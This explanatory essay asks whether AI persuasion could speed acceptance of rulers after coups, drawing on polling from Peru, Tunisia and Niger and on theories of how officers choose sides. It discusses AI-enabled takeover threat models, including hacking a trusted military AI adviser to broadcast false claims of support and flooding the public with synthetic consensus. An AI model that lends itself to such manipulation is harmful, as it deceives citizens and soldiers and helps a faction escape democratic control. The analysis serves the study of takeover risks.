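# Could AI persuasion speed the acceptance of a new ruler after a seizure of power?

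## What acceptance of a new ruler means and why it is said to take weeks

In a coup d'état, a small group unlawfully seizes control of a state by using or threatening force. In a self-coup, a leader already in office takes further powers, for instance by dissolving parliament and ruling by decree. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010.

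The physical takeover is quick. Sharp and Jenkins, in *The Anti-Coup*, a handbook on civilian defence against coups, estimate that a successful coup usually takes forty-eight hours at most. Getting institutions to obey takes longer. Soldiers may hold the ministries within hours, but the tax offices, courts, banks and distant garrisons still have to act on the new ruler's orders. A coup is easiest to reverse in this interval, before people get used to obeying. Sharp and Jenkins describe three coups that collapsed at this point. Wolfgang Kapp, whose paramilitary allies occupied Berlin on 12 March 1920, fled to Sweden on 17 March. The French units that seized Algiers in April 1961 held the city for four days. The Soviet officials who detained Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 lost control of the army within about three days.

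People who doubt that a fast, AI-assisted seizure of power could last often argue that AI can speed up the execution of a coup but not its acceptance, which takes weeks to form. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what acceptance means.

### Obedience, support and the right to rule

The word covers three things that can arrive at very different speeds.

Acquiescence means that people obey a ruler, or at least do not resist, regardless of what they think of the ruler. A tenant acquiesces in a rent increase, for example, when she considers it unfair but pays it because moving would cost more.

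Approval means that people say, in a poll or in public, that they support the ruler or the seizure. An employee who ticks "satisfied" beside the new manager's name in a staff survey has expressed approval, but nobody can tell from the survey whether he meant it.

Legitimacy means that people believe the ruler has a right to be obeyed. Sharp and Jenkins similarly define it as acceptance of a moral and political right to rule. For example, a footballer who is sent off leaves the pitch even when he thinks the referee got it wrong, although nobody would drag him away. The practical test of legitimacy is whether people keep obeying when the news is bad and enforcement is weak.

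Many rulers have had acquiescence without the other two. Davidson and his co-authors note that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana and that sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. Ten people cannot coerce a country or win it over by the next morning. Such coups succeed because almost everyone else stands aside. Sharp and Jenkins warn against mistaking this for support, since a population may oppose a coup but submit in silence because it does not know what else to do. Such obedience can fade later. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson recalls a military government in Ghana that took power, met dissatisfaction in many parts of society and ended up handing power back.

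Approval is harder to interpret than obedience. Pollsters recorded it within days of the seizures of power in Peru in 1992, Tunisia in 2021 and Niger in 2023, but a person can welcome the fall of a disliked government without believing that its successor has any right to stay. People may also engage in preference falsification, which means publicly stating a view they do not privately hold, usually because the honest answer is dangerous or would have other bad consequences. This distorts polls and keeps people from learning what others think, because if everyone who dislikes the new ruler keeps quiet, the country seems content to each of them.

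That matters because people act on second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what others believe or will do. Davidson gives the example of an army in which two thirds of the soldiers back the incumbent. If they all know this about each other, a rebel minority is outgunned. Otherwise, a tenth of the army can storm the main buildings, threaten the senior commanders into silence and announce over the radio that the military supports the new leader. Each loyal soldier hears no denial, assumes the others have switched sides, and complies without coming to like the new ruler. Theorists call this a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect others to choose. Behaviour in such a game can shift suddenly once enough people seem to have changed theirs.

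### Why acceptance might be slow

The sceptics' argument starts from the difference between holding a place and being obeyed in it. Sharp and Jenkins argue that physical control of government buildings does not by itself give political control of the state, and that control of the central state does not give control of society. Whoever seizes a school still needs teachers and pupils, they write, and whoever occupies a railway yard needs railway workers to run the trains. Zunes (2016) likewise argues, in *The Power of Noncooperation in Reversing the Illegitimate Overthrow of Governments*, that plotters who control much of the state apparatus still lack control of the country if local governments, independent institutions and the population refuse to cooperate. The same reasoning applies to computers. A group that breaks into a ministry's network can lock the staff out of it, but cannot make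 them collect taxes that way.

Obedience therefore depends on the separate judgements of many people. Sharp and Jenkins write that a new ruler needs the cooperation of administrators, judges, police, prison officials, soldiers, journalists, broadcasters, printers and technicians, among others. In Berlin in 1920, qualified people turned down posts in Kapp's cabinet, and the central bank refused him money. In Moscow in 1991, the commander of the KGB's elite Alpha Group declined to storm the Russian parliament, and state television broadcast speeches by the coup's opponents. These people held different jobs and faced different risks, so the plotters had to win over or frighten each group separately.

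Such people make up their minds partly by asking colleagues and relatives they trust. They also wait to see what their institution does, such as whether the supreme court sits, whether the bishops or the trade unions issue a statement, or whether the head of department turns up for work. Sharp and Jenkins say that plotters acquire legitimacy through endorsements from moral and religious leaders, respected politicians and past officials. People also learn from experience. Officials find out at the next payday whether the new government can pay salaries, and a judge who rules against it finds out whether it respects her ruling.

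Much of this takes time that no technology can save. A language model can write a million letters in praise of the new ruler overnight, but it cannot make payday come sooner, or make people trust a stranger's account as much as one from a brother-in-law in the police. The strongest form of the argument is that a shortage of good messages was never what made acceptance slow, which could be true even if AI writes persuasively.

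Parts of this are well supported. Sharp and Jenkins say that consolidating control takes "time and effort" even where nobody resists, and that this delay makes a defence possible. According to *Civil Resistance Against Coups* (2017), a monograph from the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict (ICNC), civilians have challenged coups through large-scale noncooperation on dozens of occasions in recent decades. But Sharp and Jenkins don't say how long the delay lasts, and the three collapses they recount are hard to reconcile with the idea that people are slow to judge a coup. Ten million French workers joined a symbolic strike on 24 April 1961, the day after President de Gaulle went on the air to forbid obedience to the rebels, so millions of people can evidently decide what to do about a coup in a day or two.

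A sceptic could object that people can refuse a new ruler faster than they can accept one. The strikers of 1961 only had to keep recognising their existing government, whereas a usurper starts with no recognition at all. This objection has some force, although the Weimar Republic was itself new in 1920 and had had little time to earn loyalty.

The more serious difficulty is that the argument doesn't apply equally well to all three kinds of acceptance. It is convincing for legitimacy, which needs a record of conduct, but much weaker for acquiescence. The soldier in Davidson's example looks at what the others seem to be doing rather than consulting a bishop or waiting for payday, and his impression of them can change between one radio bulletin and the next. So the disagreement depends partly on whether people who obey early are judging the ruler or guessing what everybody else will do. If they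 are mostly guessing, a technology that changes their guesses could work very fast.

### What *AI-Enabled Coups* claims about persuasion

Davidson and colleagues state the opposing view most fully in a report published in April 2025 by Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. The report is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in the skills that matter for seizing power, and is much more advanced than any system that existed at the time. They count persuasion among those skills, along with weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They worry that a head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company might have exclusive access to such a system.

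Persuasion matters mainly in two hypothetical scenarios. In one, a head of state with sole use of a superhuman AI workforce wins landslide elections through precisely targeted messages, and eventually gains enough influence over public opinion to dissolve the legislature without meaningful opposition. In the other, a group of officers breaks into an AI system that most of the military relies on for advice, and uses it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded.

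Outside the scenarios, the authors draw on *Seizing Power* by the political scientist Naunihal Singh to make a more general claim that coups often succeed by creating an impression of inevitable success, and that AI could help a leader create it. The methods they describe are hacking into military communications and controlling a trusted AI adviser. Both use a channel that officers already believe, and neither requires the AI to be good at changing anyone's mind by argument. A footnote lists a stronger possibility, an AI so persuasive that people would simply hand its owner the government, among the paths the authors considered but left out of their analysis. They don't judge how plausible it is. In an appendix, they concede that the size of AI's advantage in persuasion is unclear.

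The main text contains no estimate of how far AI messages move opinion and no account of how long acceptance takes. The first scenario assumes that the messages work, and their influence builds over election campaigns long before the legislature falls. This exposes a gap in the sceptics' case, which counts time from the day of the seizure. A leader already in office may by then have spent years building approval that he can rely on. The scenario is not evidence, however, that acceptance would be fast.

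Davidson and his co-authors put far more weight on a different answer to the sceptics, which is that a ruler who can replace soldiers, officials and workers with obedient machines needs less acceptance from people. They suggest that strikes and civil disobedience might then lose their force. In the AXRP interview, Davidson applies this to the Ghanaian regime that gave up power. That regime needed the rest of society to cooperate for the country to function, but sufficiently powerful AI might one day fill those places instead. If so, the weeks of waiting would matter less, however slowly people came round. This argument is about automation and depends on governments and armies having deployed such systems widely. It does not support the idea that AI can make people accept a ruler sooner. When the interviewer asked how much evidence there was for the relevant capabilities, Davidson first cited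 a few recent studies of AI persuasion that had surprised him, and added that he could not remember the details.

### Three routes and four audiences

There are three ways in which AI might hurry acceptance along, and they act on different beliefs.

Personalised messages are arguments written for one recipient, using what the sender knows about that person, to change the recipient's own opinion of the ruler. Experimenters measure their success as a persuasion effect, which is the difference in percentage points between the average opinion or behaviour of people who received a message and that of a control group who did not. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 per cent of the control group think the new government should be obeyed, against 46 per cent of those who read the message. The effect is 6 points. The effect on a country can be much smaller than the effect among paid participants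 who all read the message, because it also depends on reach and persistence. Reach is the share of the population that receives the message and attends to it. If a quarter do, and the rest keep their opinions, national opinion moves by 1.5 points. Persistence is the share of the effect still measurable after a stated time. If a third remains after a month, the national shift is then half a point.

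Synthetic consensus is the false appearance, made with fake accounts or media, that many people agree. It is meant to change second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what other people believe. A shopkeeper who detests the new ruler may still take down a protest poster if every comment under the local news seems to welcome him. Small effects could matter more here than the number of people persuaded suggests, because in a coordination game a slight shift in expectations can tip a group that was already close to acting, though it can also have no effect if the group was not close.

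Flooding means publishing so much material that reliable information becomes hard to find or trust. It need not convince anybody. Sharp and Jenkins write that plotters need the population to be "supportive, confused, or just passive", and flooding might confuse people. Davidson and colleagues write that one reason most of an army may fail to intervene against a small coup is uncertainty about what is happening until it is too late. Flooding is the least likely of the three routes to build legitimacy, since people who trust nothing have little reason to trust the ruler. It may also hinder him if it makes his own proclamations hard to find or trust.

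The people a new ruler has to reach also differ. Officers matter first because they can end a coup by force, and they may have only hours to decide. They care a lot about what other officers will do, and they can find out through telephones, command networks and old classmates. Fake civilians online would therefore sway them much less than word from a nearby barracks. This is presumably why the officers in the report's second scenario have to break into a system that the military already trusts.

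Officials and judges have longer to decide whether to comply, and more documents to consider. A new ruler needs their signatures on payments, appointments and rulings, and they can delay without openly refusing. In Algeria in 1961, for example, civil servants hid documents, and orders and files went missing. A tailored legal argument might give a hesitant judge an excuse to comply, but her decision would also depend on her training, her colleagues' opinion of her and her guess about who will be in charge next year.

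AI persuasion is most obviously useful for reaching the public, since no human staff could write individually to millions of people. But in the early days, a usurper needs less from the public than from any other audience. Acquiescence is enough, which means that people go to work and stay off the streets. Approval or legitimacy may come later or not at all.

Foreign governments decide whether to recognise the new ruler, trade with him, lend to him or impose sanctions. They have their own embassies and intelligence services, and may act on their own interests whatever the local population thinks. Propaganda is more likely to influence them indirectly, by making the country look calmer or more united than it is. Sharp and Jenkins doubt that outside pressure can prevent or unseat an internal takeover. They think it can at best support people inside the country who are already able to resist.

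## Peru 1992, Tunisia 2021 and Niger 2023: approval measured within days

Approval is the easiest kind of acceptance to time, because pollsters can ask about it the morning after a seizure of power. Polls showing large majorities in favour appeared within two days in Peru, five days in Tunisia and two weeks in Niger. The seizures in Peru and Tunisia happened before ChatGPT existed, and accounts of Niger's describe a television announcement, street marches and a packed stadium rather than AI propaganda. These cases therefore give an idea of how fast approval can appear without AI persuasion, and of how much time AI persuasion could save.

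### Peru: one self-coup, several percentages

Alberto Fujimori, a university rector with no political past, won Peru's presidency in 1990. The country had hyperinflation and was at war with Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement. His party held only 46 of the 242 seats in Congress. On the night of Sunday 5 April 1992, he announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and reorganising the courts. According to the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Impact of the April 1992 Coup* (1994), the authorities put the heads of both chambers under house arrest, and the army confirmed its support the next day.

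The polling firm Apoyo presented results from Lima forty-eight hours after the announcement. Infobae (2022), a Latin American news site, reports that 71 per cent of respondents approved of dissolving Congress and 89 per cent favoured restructuring the judiciary.

Later accounts give different percentages, mostly because they draw on different poll questions. *Democracia autoritaria* (Pérez Crespo, 2010) collects Apoyo's ratings of Fujimori himself. In *Popularidad del autogolpe* (2012) and a 2017 column for El Comercio, Torres, who was Apoyo's manager in the early 1990s, recalls what the polls found about Congress. The Canadian board cites a newsletter's figure for the coup as a whole.

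| Result | Question | Date and sample | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | Approve of dissolving Congress | Lima, within 48 hours | Infobae |
| 79% | Approve of Fujimori as head of state | National poll, report of 11 April (Lima 82%, Arequipa 88%) | Pérez Crespo |
| 81% | Approve of Fujimori as president | Lima, April | Pérez Crespo |
| 80% | Approve of dissolving Congress | 1992, sample not stated | Torres |
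| 71.7% | Support the coup | April, pollster and sample not stated | Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada |
| 71% | Would disapprove of Fujimori if he did not soon restore constitutional rule | Soon after the coup, sample not stated | El Comercio |

The 80 per cent may come from the national poll of 11 April, which also included a question on the dissolution. If so, it differs from the first 71 per cent because it covers the whole country after several days rather than the capital after two. Published figures of 73 and 85 per cent match none of these results and are best left aside until somebody traces them to a questionnaire.

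In Lima, approval of Fujimori as president rose from 53 per cent in March 1992 to 81 per cent in April. This is the most useful comparison because the same pollster asked the same question in the same city both times. The 28-point rise in a month shows that approval does not need many weeks to form.

But this approval was conditional. Torres writes in El Comercio that people backed the closure of Congress on the understanding that it was temporary. Eighty per cent expected the government to keep to the electoral timetable, and 96 per cent thought it important that the government respect press freedom. Three and a half weeks after the coup, The Christian Science Monitor's *Peruvian Opposition Fails to Sap Wide Support for Fujimori Coup* reported euphoric rallies for the president and a poll in which 90 per cent wanted a return to constitutional rule. Fujimori had won approval but not legitimacy.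 Many people did not think that he had broken with democracy. In a Lima poll that April, 51 per cent called the new regime democratic and 33 per cent called it dictatorial.

Support for the coup itself also fell quickly. The Canadian board's figure dropped from 71.7 per cent in April to 40.9 per cent by June. Fujimori's personal rating held up better, at 61 per cent in early March 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Year Later, Peru's Leader Defends Coup* (1993). But police had captured Abimael Guzmán, the founder of Shining Path, in September 1992, and annual inflation had by then fallen from 7,650 per cent in 1990 to 56 per cent. The 1993 rating is therefore poor evidence that the approval of April 1992 would have lasted without these results. When asked again in 2012, 47 per cent of Peruvians thought the dissolution had been necessary, but only 37 per cent said they would approve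 of it if they could go back.

### Tunisia: 87 per cent in three days

On 25 July 2021, Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, suspended parliament for thirty days, dismissed the prime minister and lifted the immunity of members of parliament. Emrhod Consulting, a Tunisian polling firm, surveyed people in all 24 governorates from 26 to 28 July for a television channel and a business news site, and found that 87 per cent supported the measures. Zoja (2021), in *Saïed had Carefully Paved the Way for the Suspension of Democracy*, notes that 42 per cent of respondents in the same poll were worried about the country's future, while 46 per cent were not. Many respondents must therefore have supported the measures while worrying about the future.

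Two weeks after the seizure, Aliriza (2021) wrote in *The Tunisian president's political capital is finite* that the methods behind polls like this one were unclear. But he did not doubt that the measures were popular, because crowds had come out to celebrate straight after Saied's broadcast, despite a night curfew. A hashtag campaign also backed Saied online, but it can hardly explain celebrations that began within minutes. Aliriza expected the enthusiasm to fade, since Saied was now the only person left to blame for the pandemic, the poor public services and the cost of living.

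Saied's approval did fade, but slowly. In September, he announced that he would rule by decree. In an Emrhod poll of 1,000 people that November, 72 per cent were satisfied with him as president. The National's *Saied’s popularity slips as fears over Tunisia’s economy grow*, published that December, puts the fall since July at ten per cent, which implies a starting point of 80 to 82 per cent. Comparing the 72 per cent with the earlier 87 per cent would exaggerate the decline, because the 87 per cent measured approval of his measures rather than of Saied himself. Nabil Belaam, the head of Emrhod, blamed the economy for the fall. Even so, 79 per cent said they would vote for Saied, and his nearest rival had 5 per cent.

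In all these polls, interviewers questioned people directly, by telephone or face to face. Their president had just taken control of the prosecution service, so some respondents may have lied.

### How a survey can count hidden opponents

According to Inkyfada, a Tunisian news site, the researchers Amr Yakout and Robert Kubinec surveyed 830 Tunisians online at least a year after the seizure, when courts were trying politicians and journalists for criticising the state. They asked half of the respondents directly whether they opposed Saied's moves to change the constitution and close parliament. About 30 per cent of that half said yes.

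The other half saw one statement that their mother's birthday was in January, February or March, and another that they opposed Saied's moves. They did not have to say which was true of them, only to choose between "both are true or neither is" and "one of the two is true". A man who chooses the second answer may be an opponent whose mother has her birthday in July, or a supporter whose mother has hers in February. Neither the researchers nor police who obtained the data could tell which.

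They can still work out the total, because about a quarter of all birthdays fall in those three months. If 200 of 400 respondents oppose Saied, a quarter of those opponents, or 50 people, have a mother with an early birthday, so both statements are true of them. Three quarters of the other 200, or 150 people, have a mother with a later birthday, so neither statement is true of them. That makes 200 people, or 50 per cent, who should choose "both or neither". If only 120 of the 400 were opponents, the total would be 30 plus 210, or 60 per cent of respondents.

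In general, if *s* is the share who choose "both or neither" and *o* is the share of opponents, then

*s* = 0.25*o* + 0.75(1 − *o*) = 0.75 − 0.5*o*, and so *o* = 1.5 − 2*s*.

Yakout and Kubinec estimated that about 50 per cent of Tunisians opposed the seizure, some 20 points more than said so when asked directly. They interpreted the gap as the share of people who were afraid to admit their opposition.

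This protection makes the estimate less precise. Every point of error in *s* becomes two points in *o*, which helps to explain why the plausible range for opposition runs from 40 to 60 per cent. A more awkward problem is that random answers would also produce an estimate of 50 per cent. People who ignore the instructions and tick a box at random choose each answer half the time, and the formula turns that into 50 per cent opposed. Random answers therefore make the estimate too high whenever true opposition is below half, contrary to Inkyfada's statement that respondents who distrusted the method could only make it too low. If 30 per cent were opposed and half the sample ticked at random, the survey would report 40 per cent. The survey probably did pick up some real hidden opposition, because men came out about ten points more opposed than women, and young people more opposed than old, and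 random ticking would not produce those differences. But the true gap could well be smaller than 20 points.

Nobody ran such a survey in the first week, and fear had probably grown by the time of the trials. But even if 20 per cent of Tunisians were already hiding their opposition in July 2021, correcting for this preference falsification would reduce the 87 per cent to 67, still a clear majority.

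### Niger: a fast poll of the wrong people

On 26 July 2023, Niger's presidential guard detained the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. The first demonstrators supported him, and mutinous soldiers dispersed them, according to the *Fact Sheet* (2023) from ACLED, an organisation that records political violence. Demonstrations for the junta followed. By 27 July the armed forces had joined the junta, before anyone had measured public opinion.

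The first poll came from Premise Data, a firm that pays people to complete tasks through a smartphone app. The Russian state agency TASS reported the results on 8 August in *Poll reveals Nigeriens’ overwhelming support of coup*, taking them from The Economist. In the TASS report, 78 per cent supported the junta's actions, and 73 per cent wanted it to stay for an extended period or until new elections. The text of The Economist's *Hopes for a diplomatic solution are fading* gives these figures as 79 and 78 per cent respectively, perhaps because more answers had come in.

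The sample was small and consisted mainly of educated men, 62 per cent of them in the capital, Niamey. The Economist itself warned that they might not represent the country, and they did differ from the general population. About half of Nigeriens had no formal schooling, and only 26 per cent were connected to the national electricity grid, according to Tuki (2023), in *What does the population in Niger think about a military government?*. A representative survey would have taken too long during the crisis. Interviewers for the International Republican Institute's *Public Opinion Survey* (2021) spent 16 days in October 2020 questioning 1,668 people in person, whereas the Premise results were first reported only 13 days after the coup.

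Poulson raises a different objection in *Pollster for Niger coup support is a surveillance platform*, that Premise had pitched its services to American special forces. This is a reason to want more detail about the firm's methods, but it does not explain why the firm would overstate support for a junta whose aid Washington had just cut off.

The poll's date matters more, because respondents were judging the junta while their neighbours were talking about invading. On 30 July, the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), the regional bloc, gave the junta a week to reinstate Bazoum and threatened to use force if it refused. The deadline expired on 6 August, and the poll results appeared two days later. A vegetable-seller in Niamey told The Economist that civilians would fight alongside the army if foreign troops came. Someone who felt that way might have declared support for the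 generals without preferring them to Bazoum. Between 54 and 57 per cent of respondents opposed foreign intervention, depending on the version of the results. About half of those in favour wanted Russia to do it, presumably on the junta's side.

Better evidence about ordinary Nigeriens comes from before the coup. Afrobarometer, a research network that surveys African countries, interviewed a representative sample of 1,200 people in Niger in 2022. Tuki reports that 50 per cent approved of the army coming in to govern the country, up from 32 per cent in 2020, and 69 per cent said the armed forces may take over if elected leaders abuse their power. Bazoum was still in office, so respondents had no junta to fear.

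### What foreign governments can reverse

ECOWAS had some reason to expect that a threat could work. In 2017, a Senegalese-led force moved against Yahya Jammeh, the president of the Gambia, who had lost an election and refused to leave. According to The Economist, he gave in as soon as the troops advanced. In Sierra Leone, ECOWAS forces restored an elected president about eight months after soldiers ousted him in 1997. A foreign army can undo a seizure that the local army has accepted, even long after the first week.

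Niger was a much harder case than the Gambia. It is more than a hundred times larger, and the junta had a Western-trained army and held Bazoum hostage. Burkina Faso and Mali, both under military rule, said they would treat an intervention as an act of war against them. Algeria and Chad also opposed intervention, as reportedly did most senators in Nigeria, whose troops ECOWAS would have needed. The response to earlier coups in the Sahel also weakened the threat. Barnett (2023) argues in *The Risk of a West African War* that regional and Western governments had responded too feebly to those coups, and that each one seemed to prepare the way for the next.

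Without an invasion, ECOWAS had to rely on isolation. Its members closed borders, suspended financial transactions and froze Niger's assets abroad. Nigeria cut off an electricity supply that reportedly met up to 70 per cent of the country's needs, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Such measures are meant to make a new ruler fail at basic tasks of government such as paying salaries and supplying electricity. They also affect what officials expect. An official who thinks the old president may be back within the week has a reason to stall, but loses it once foreign governments start dealing with the new ruler. Recognition can therefore speed up acquiescence at home without changing anyone's opinion of the ruler. The junta named 21 ministers, let the deadline pass and later took Niger out of ECOWAS. Inclusive Peace (2026) found no sign in late 2025 that it planned to return power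 to civilians in the short term.

Foreign pressure achieved more in Peru, even though Fujimori was far more popular, with domestic approval of about 80 per cent. Lenders froze aid after the self-coup. On 21 April 1992, Fujimori offered a plebiscite on constitutional reforms that his own cabinet would draft. By 18 May, he had told a meeting of the Organization of American States that he was willing to hold elections for a new congress. The researcher Enrique Obando told the Los Angeles Times that pressure from the United States and the organisation had helped persuade him. But the pressure did not restore the old Congress either. Two major opposition parties boycotted the election that November, and Fujimori's supporters won a majority.

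Propaganda might have influenced the foreign response to the coup in Niger by making the junta look popular. The Economist wrote that a key consideration for ECOWAS was whether Nigeriens would welcome foreign troops, and a hurried poll was nearly the only evidence available. Under a seven-day ultimatum, it helps a junta to look popular by the fifth day. Yet the other obstacles to intervention did not depend on opinion in Niger. A Nigerian official mentioned that imams in northern Nigeria were preaching against an intervention, so public opinion in Nigeria may have mattered most that week.

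### Approval created in days, or grievances built over years

The polls show approval within days of the seizures, but they do not show that it was new. A seizure might win people over, or it might let them express a discontent they had felt for years.

Peru has the best evidence for the second explanation. In December 1991, four months before the self-coup, 67 per cent of people in Lima told Apoyo that Congress and the judiciary were doing a bad job in the fight against the guerrillas. In April, 71 per cent approved of closing Congress. The questions differ, but the figures are close enough that opinions of Congress may hardly have changed. Monzón Arribas, Roiz Célix and Fernández Antón, in *Perfiles de una cultura política autoritaria*, also found very negative views of Congress and the parties in four Peruvian cities in 1992. Opinion of Fujimori did improve, because people who already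 despised Congress gave him credit for closing it.

Tunisia looks similar, but the evidence is thinner. Zoja's interviewees describe a parliament where arguments had turned into physical violence. Hospitals were short of oxygen during a Covid wave, and only about 7 per cent of the population had been vaccinated. Nobody seems to have asked Tunisians before 25 July whether they wanted parliament suspended, so the size of the change in opinion is unknown.

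Niger fits less well, because most people there were not desperate to be rid of Bazoum. Jepson, a researcher at the polling firm ORB International, reports that 60 per cent of Nigeriens thought in July 2023 that their country was going in the right direction. Before the coups in Mali and Burkina Faso, 73 per cent of Malians and 88 per cent of Burkinabè had thought theirs was going in the wrong direction. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) doubted the junta's complaint of economic mismanagement because Niger's economy had grown by an estimated 11.5 per cent in 2022. Deaths in the conflict with jihadist groups were lower in the first half of 2023 than in any equivalent period since 2018.

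Many were used to soldiers in government, however. ORB found that 70 per cent preferred army rule in the months before the coup, while 81 per cent also supported elected leaders, so many must have said yes to both. Africa in Fact, using Afrobarometer data from 39 countries, found that each additional successful coup in a country's past was associated with about 9 per cent higher odds of a more favourable view of army rule. This is only a correlation, and some people living under juntas may have answered out of fear, but it suggests that decades of familiarity with army rule can lead people to accept a new ruler, as anger did in Peru.

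History alone doesn't fully explain this approval, though. Support for the Peruvian coup fell 30 points between April and June, which would be unlikely if the seizure had only exposed settled opinions. Some of the early enthusiasm must have been a response to events at the time. Most plausibly, years of discontent, or of familiarity with soldiers in power, made people ready to approve, and the seizure turned this readiness into declared support within days.

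Each explanation puts a different limit on how much time AI could save. If Fujimori's broadcast and the events around it created the approval, they did so in about two days, so AI could have saved him at most two days. If the approval rested on older grievances, AI could have saved time only in the months or years before the seizure, when those grievances were building. A Western diplomat told The Christian Science Monitor that Fujimori's "campaign of many months to discredit Congress" had worked. AI might shorten such a campaign, but how much would depend on whether messages can turn people against a legislature they do not already dislike, which the Peruvian figures don't measure.

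Quick approval also would not have spared these rulers the later difficulty of keeping it. Niger's junta faced an attempted coup involving frontline soldiers on 29 August 2026, after three years of worsening security. Salah Ben Hammou, who studies military coups, argues in The Conversation's *Niger’s failed coup is a warning to the Sahel’s military rulers* (2026) that early support can erode when new rulers fail to deliver. Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, found that most Africans who would back a coup against bad leaders also want the army to return to barracks afterwards, so a ruler who intends to stay can expect their approval to be temporary.

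### The seizures that nobody polls

Peru, Tunisia and Niger are a skewed sample. They are well known partly because the polls were so lopsided, and a ruler has good reason to allow polling when he expects a favourable result. Pollsters rarely survey the public about a coup that collapses after four days. The Premise (2022) poll after that year's second coup in Burkina Faso, in which 60 per cent expressed some support, is another case of a favourable poll after a successful coup.

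Leaders can also choose when to seize power. Fujimori waited twenty months, until Congress was deeply unpopular and inflation was under control. If leaders act when the public already supports them, approval will be high after seizures even where the seizure changed nobody's mind.

In El Comercio, Torres offers Venezuela as a counterexample. In 2017, Nicolás Maduro's government moved to strip the National Assembly of its functions, much as Fujimori had done to his Congress. About 80 per cent of Venezuelans rejected the move, about the same share as had approved of Fujimori's action in Peru in 1992. Maduro still stayed in office for years. An unpopular ruler like him would have the most to gain from persuasive AI, but Peruvians' quick approval of Fujimori does not show how fast AI could win people over to such a ruler.

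## Ghana, Turkey and Pakistan: how officers and judges decide whom to obey

An unpopular ruler can stay in office for years if officers carry out his orders and judges treat them as law. If a usurper has to win over officers and judges by argument, persuasive AI could save him time. The best evidence about officers comes from Ghana, where soldiers repeatedly tried to overthrow the government between 1967 and 1981, and from Turkey, where a coup collapsed overnight in July 2016. The clearest case for judges is Pakistan, where the Supreme Court accepted the coup of October 1958 as lawful within three weeks.

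### Why officers back the side they expect to win

Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* (2014) is the source of Davidson and colleagues' claim that coups often succeed by looking inevitable. Singh interviewed Ghanaian officers who had taken part in coups or opposed them, and compiled a dataset of coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000. According to Good Authority, a political science site, he studied seven of the Ghanaian attempts closely.

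*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) describes two older theories. One treats a coup as a battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, and the other treats it as an election among soldiers, which the more popular side wins. Singh rejects both. Most of the officers he interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They thought of their own interests and of the soldiers under them, and chose the side that was more likely to win.

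According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Singh's formal model is a coordination game known as the battle of the sexes. A couple are deciding how to spend an evening. She prefers the opera and he prefers the boxing, but each would rather go to the other's event together than to their own alone.

Suppose two officers in a coup must each choose between staying loyal to the government and joining the rebels. One of them prefers the government. With invented numbers, he gets 2 points if both stay loyal, 1 point if both join the rebels, and 0 if they end up on opposite sides. If he thinks the other officer will join the rebels with probability *p*, joining earns him *p* points on average and staying loyal earns him 2(1 − *p*). Joining is better for him when *p* is above two thirds, so he will then help bring down a government he would rather keep.

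Officers dread a split because it can lead to civil war. In *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), a Democracy Paradox podcast interview, Singh points to Spain, where a coup that neither succeeded nor collapsed turned into a long and bloody war. He says officers sometimes describe backing the side that was starting to win, even though they preferred the other, because they thought stability mattered more than their own politics.

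Plotters therefore have a reason to lie about how many people are with them, as the rebels do over the radio in Davidson's example of the divided army. Sutton (2016) reports in *Seizing Power*, a review of Singh's book, that Singh calls this "making a fact", since officers who believe the claim join and so make it true. This is why plotters so often head for a radio or television station and why, in Singh's account, effective broadcasts claim victory rather than argue for a cause. Singh says in On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that even the phrase "the military" is part of the bluff, since one faction of the army is usually fighting another.

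Many broadcasts also argue a cause. Singh notes in the Democracy Paradox interview that coup leaders since the Cold War have tended to deny staging a coup and to promise a quick return to democracy. He links the change to the sanctions that coups began to attract. These denials and promises are therefore probably meant for foreign governments and lenders at least as much as for officers.

### How good is the evidence for Singh's theory?

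Singh sorts coups by whether their leaders come from the top, middle or bottom of the army, and finds that coups led by higher-ranking officers are more likely to succeed. He attributes this to generals having more ways to shape what other officers believe. A chief of staff can call the regional commanders to a meeting and tell them that the army has decided to take power, while a lieutenant has to capture a transmitter and hope that brigadiers believe him. Singh also finds that coups are more likely to succeed where earlier ones did, presumably because officers expect the others to go along again.

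Neither pattern proves the theory. Sutton points out that higher rank may bring more troops and weapons, in which case the battle theory would predict the same result. Selection is also a problem. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters act as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so success rates measure how much risk they will accept. A desperate lieutenant might attempt a coup at odds that a comfortable general would refuse, and lieutenants would then fail more often even if rank gave generals no advantage in spreading beliefs.

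Singh counts a coup as successful if it displaces the government for at least one week and a substantively different one takes over (quoted in Anderson 2016, *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*). His data can therefore show who acquiesced in the first week, but they are not evidence of legitimacy inside or outside the army.

The case studies show the mechanism more directly, though it does not always favour the plotters. In 1967, junior officers in Ghana tried to overthrow the military council that had taken power a year earlier. They gained control of the broadcasts, and the confusion discouraged senior officers from resisting. Then mid-ranking officers loyal to the council confronted the plotters and arrested them. The Strategy Bridge's reviewer, Beth Rabinowitz, thinks this a strange example for Singh to choose, because loyalty mattered more than messaging. Singh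 could reply that the bluff worked on officers who only heard the radio. But it evidently failed with those who met the plotters in person, so it only delayed the plotters' defeat by some hours.

In Moscow in 1991, it was the coup's opponents who bluffed successfully. By Singh's account, as Orbach retells it, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who led the resistance. Yeltsin's camp used misinformation to convince the public and the army that the plotters had no support and that soldiers were deserting them in great numbers. The plotters lost confidence in their own troops and called off the attack on the parliament. Exaggerated claims about who was on which side helped decide the coup within three days, without the use of AI.

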